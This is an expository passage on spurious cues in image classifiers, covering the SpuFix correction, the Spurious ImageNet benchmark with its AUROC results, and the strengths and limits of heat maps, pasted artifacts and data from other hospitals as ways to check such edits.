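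To interpret the components, the researchers used a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. With such a network, changing a plain grey image to increase a component's contribution produces a recognisable picture. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class. A machine-learning researcher inspected these pictures alongside heat maps and the five training images on which each component was strongest. The researcher marked a component as spurious if its picture mainly showed something other than the class's object, the training images consistently contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object.

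The inspection took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and identified 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and kept 322, in 233 classes. They include graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus plants for koalas and water jets for fireboats. Nobody had told the labellers which cues to expect. An earlier search of ImageNet, which examined five neurons per class and used looser criteria, had found spurious features in 357 classes but missed the bird feeder.

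The correction, SpuFix, removes only the positive contributions of the set $S_k$ of spurious components:

$$f_k'(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max(\alpha_l(x),\,0)$$

The method requires no new training labels, retraining or choice of strength. For other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class, which avoids repeating the inspection.

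As a test, they collected photographs that show the cue without the object, such as feeders without hummingbirds. They ranked nine million images from OpenImages by $\alpha_l$. From these they kept images that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class, but in which two people agreed that the object was absent. The dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 images for each of 100 cues. The score is the AUROC for separating these photographs from real images of the class, averaged over the classes. A classifier that ignored the cues should score 1.

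| Classifier | AUROC, unedited | AUROC, SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy, unedited | ImageNet accuracy, SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the cues | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

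The large gain in the first row is partly circular, because the researchers chose the test photographs for their high $\alpha_l$, and SpuFix removes exactly that quantity from this network. The other networks are a fairer test, although their corrections also derive from $\alpha_l$. On these, SpuFix closes between 3% and 21% of the gap to a perfect score. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on the larger dataset, in which feeders and flags have their own classes, helped far more than SpuFix.

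Accuracy on the standard test images hardly changes, but this isn't evidence of whether the edit worked, because those images contain the same cues as the training images. Neuhaus and colleagues consider the first network's loss of 0.6 points a rather good sign, because in classes such as "puck" the cropped test image often doesn't show the object. A network can classify such an image correctly only by using the cue.

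### Checking an edit without a balanced test

Data from another hospital can reveal a cue that nobody has thought of, which the other substitutes can rarely do. It can't reveal a cue that the hospitals share. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that recognises the tube might do well at every hospital yet miss the patients without one, who are those needing a diagnosis. A lower score at another hospital doesn't prove that a cue caused the drop, because patients and labelling rules also differ. The new hospital must also have enough cases. With 39 positive images, as in Indiana, one could easily overlook an improvement of several points.

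Heat maps need no new data, but they can make the worse edit look better. In the experiment with the planted words, adding the direction to EfficientNet raised accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, while the share of the heat map on the words rose slightly. Penalising the pixels in VGG-16 cut that share from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy only reached 32.4%, compared with 85.4% on images without the words. Someone judging by heat maps alone would have picked the penalty, even though the classifier remained inaccurate. The penalty trains the network to be less sensitive in the area that the heat map measures, so a low share there is weak evidence of success. Heat maps are also hard to interpret when the cue is spread across the whole image. A network that recognises a hospital by its image processing might have a heat map centred on the lungs.

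Pasting an artifact into an image tests the classifier's behaviour directly and changes little else in the image. It works best for artifacts with clear outlines, such as rulers and band-aids, but someone must already have found the artifact. One hospital's entire imaging process would be hard to paste onto another's X-rays. As the skin patches suggest, a network may also respond to traces of the pasting, especially if pasted images were used for the edit. Refitting on one kind of pasted image and testing on another, or on a few real examples, would be safer.

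Collected photographs avoid such traces. But those in Spurious ImageNet cover only half of the problem, because they show feeders without hummingbirds and not hummingbirds away from feeders. SpuFix can only lower a class's score, so it could help with hummingbirds away from feeders only by lowering the score of a competing class. For medical images, suitable photographs may not exist. None of the more than 2,500 malignant lesions in the skin archive had a patch beside it.
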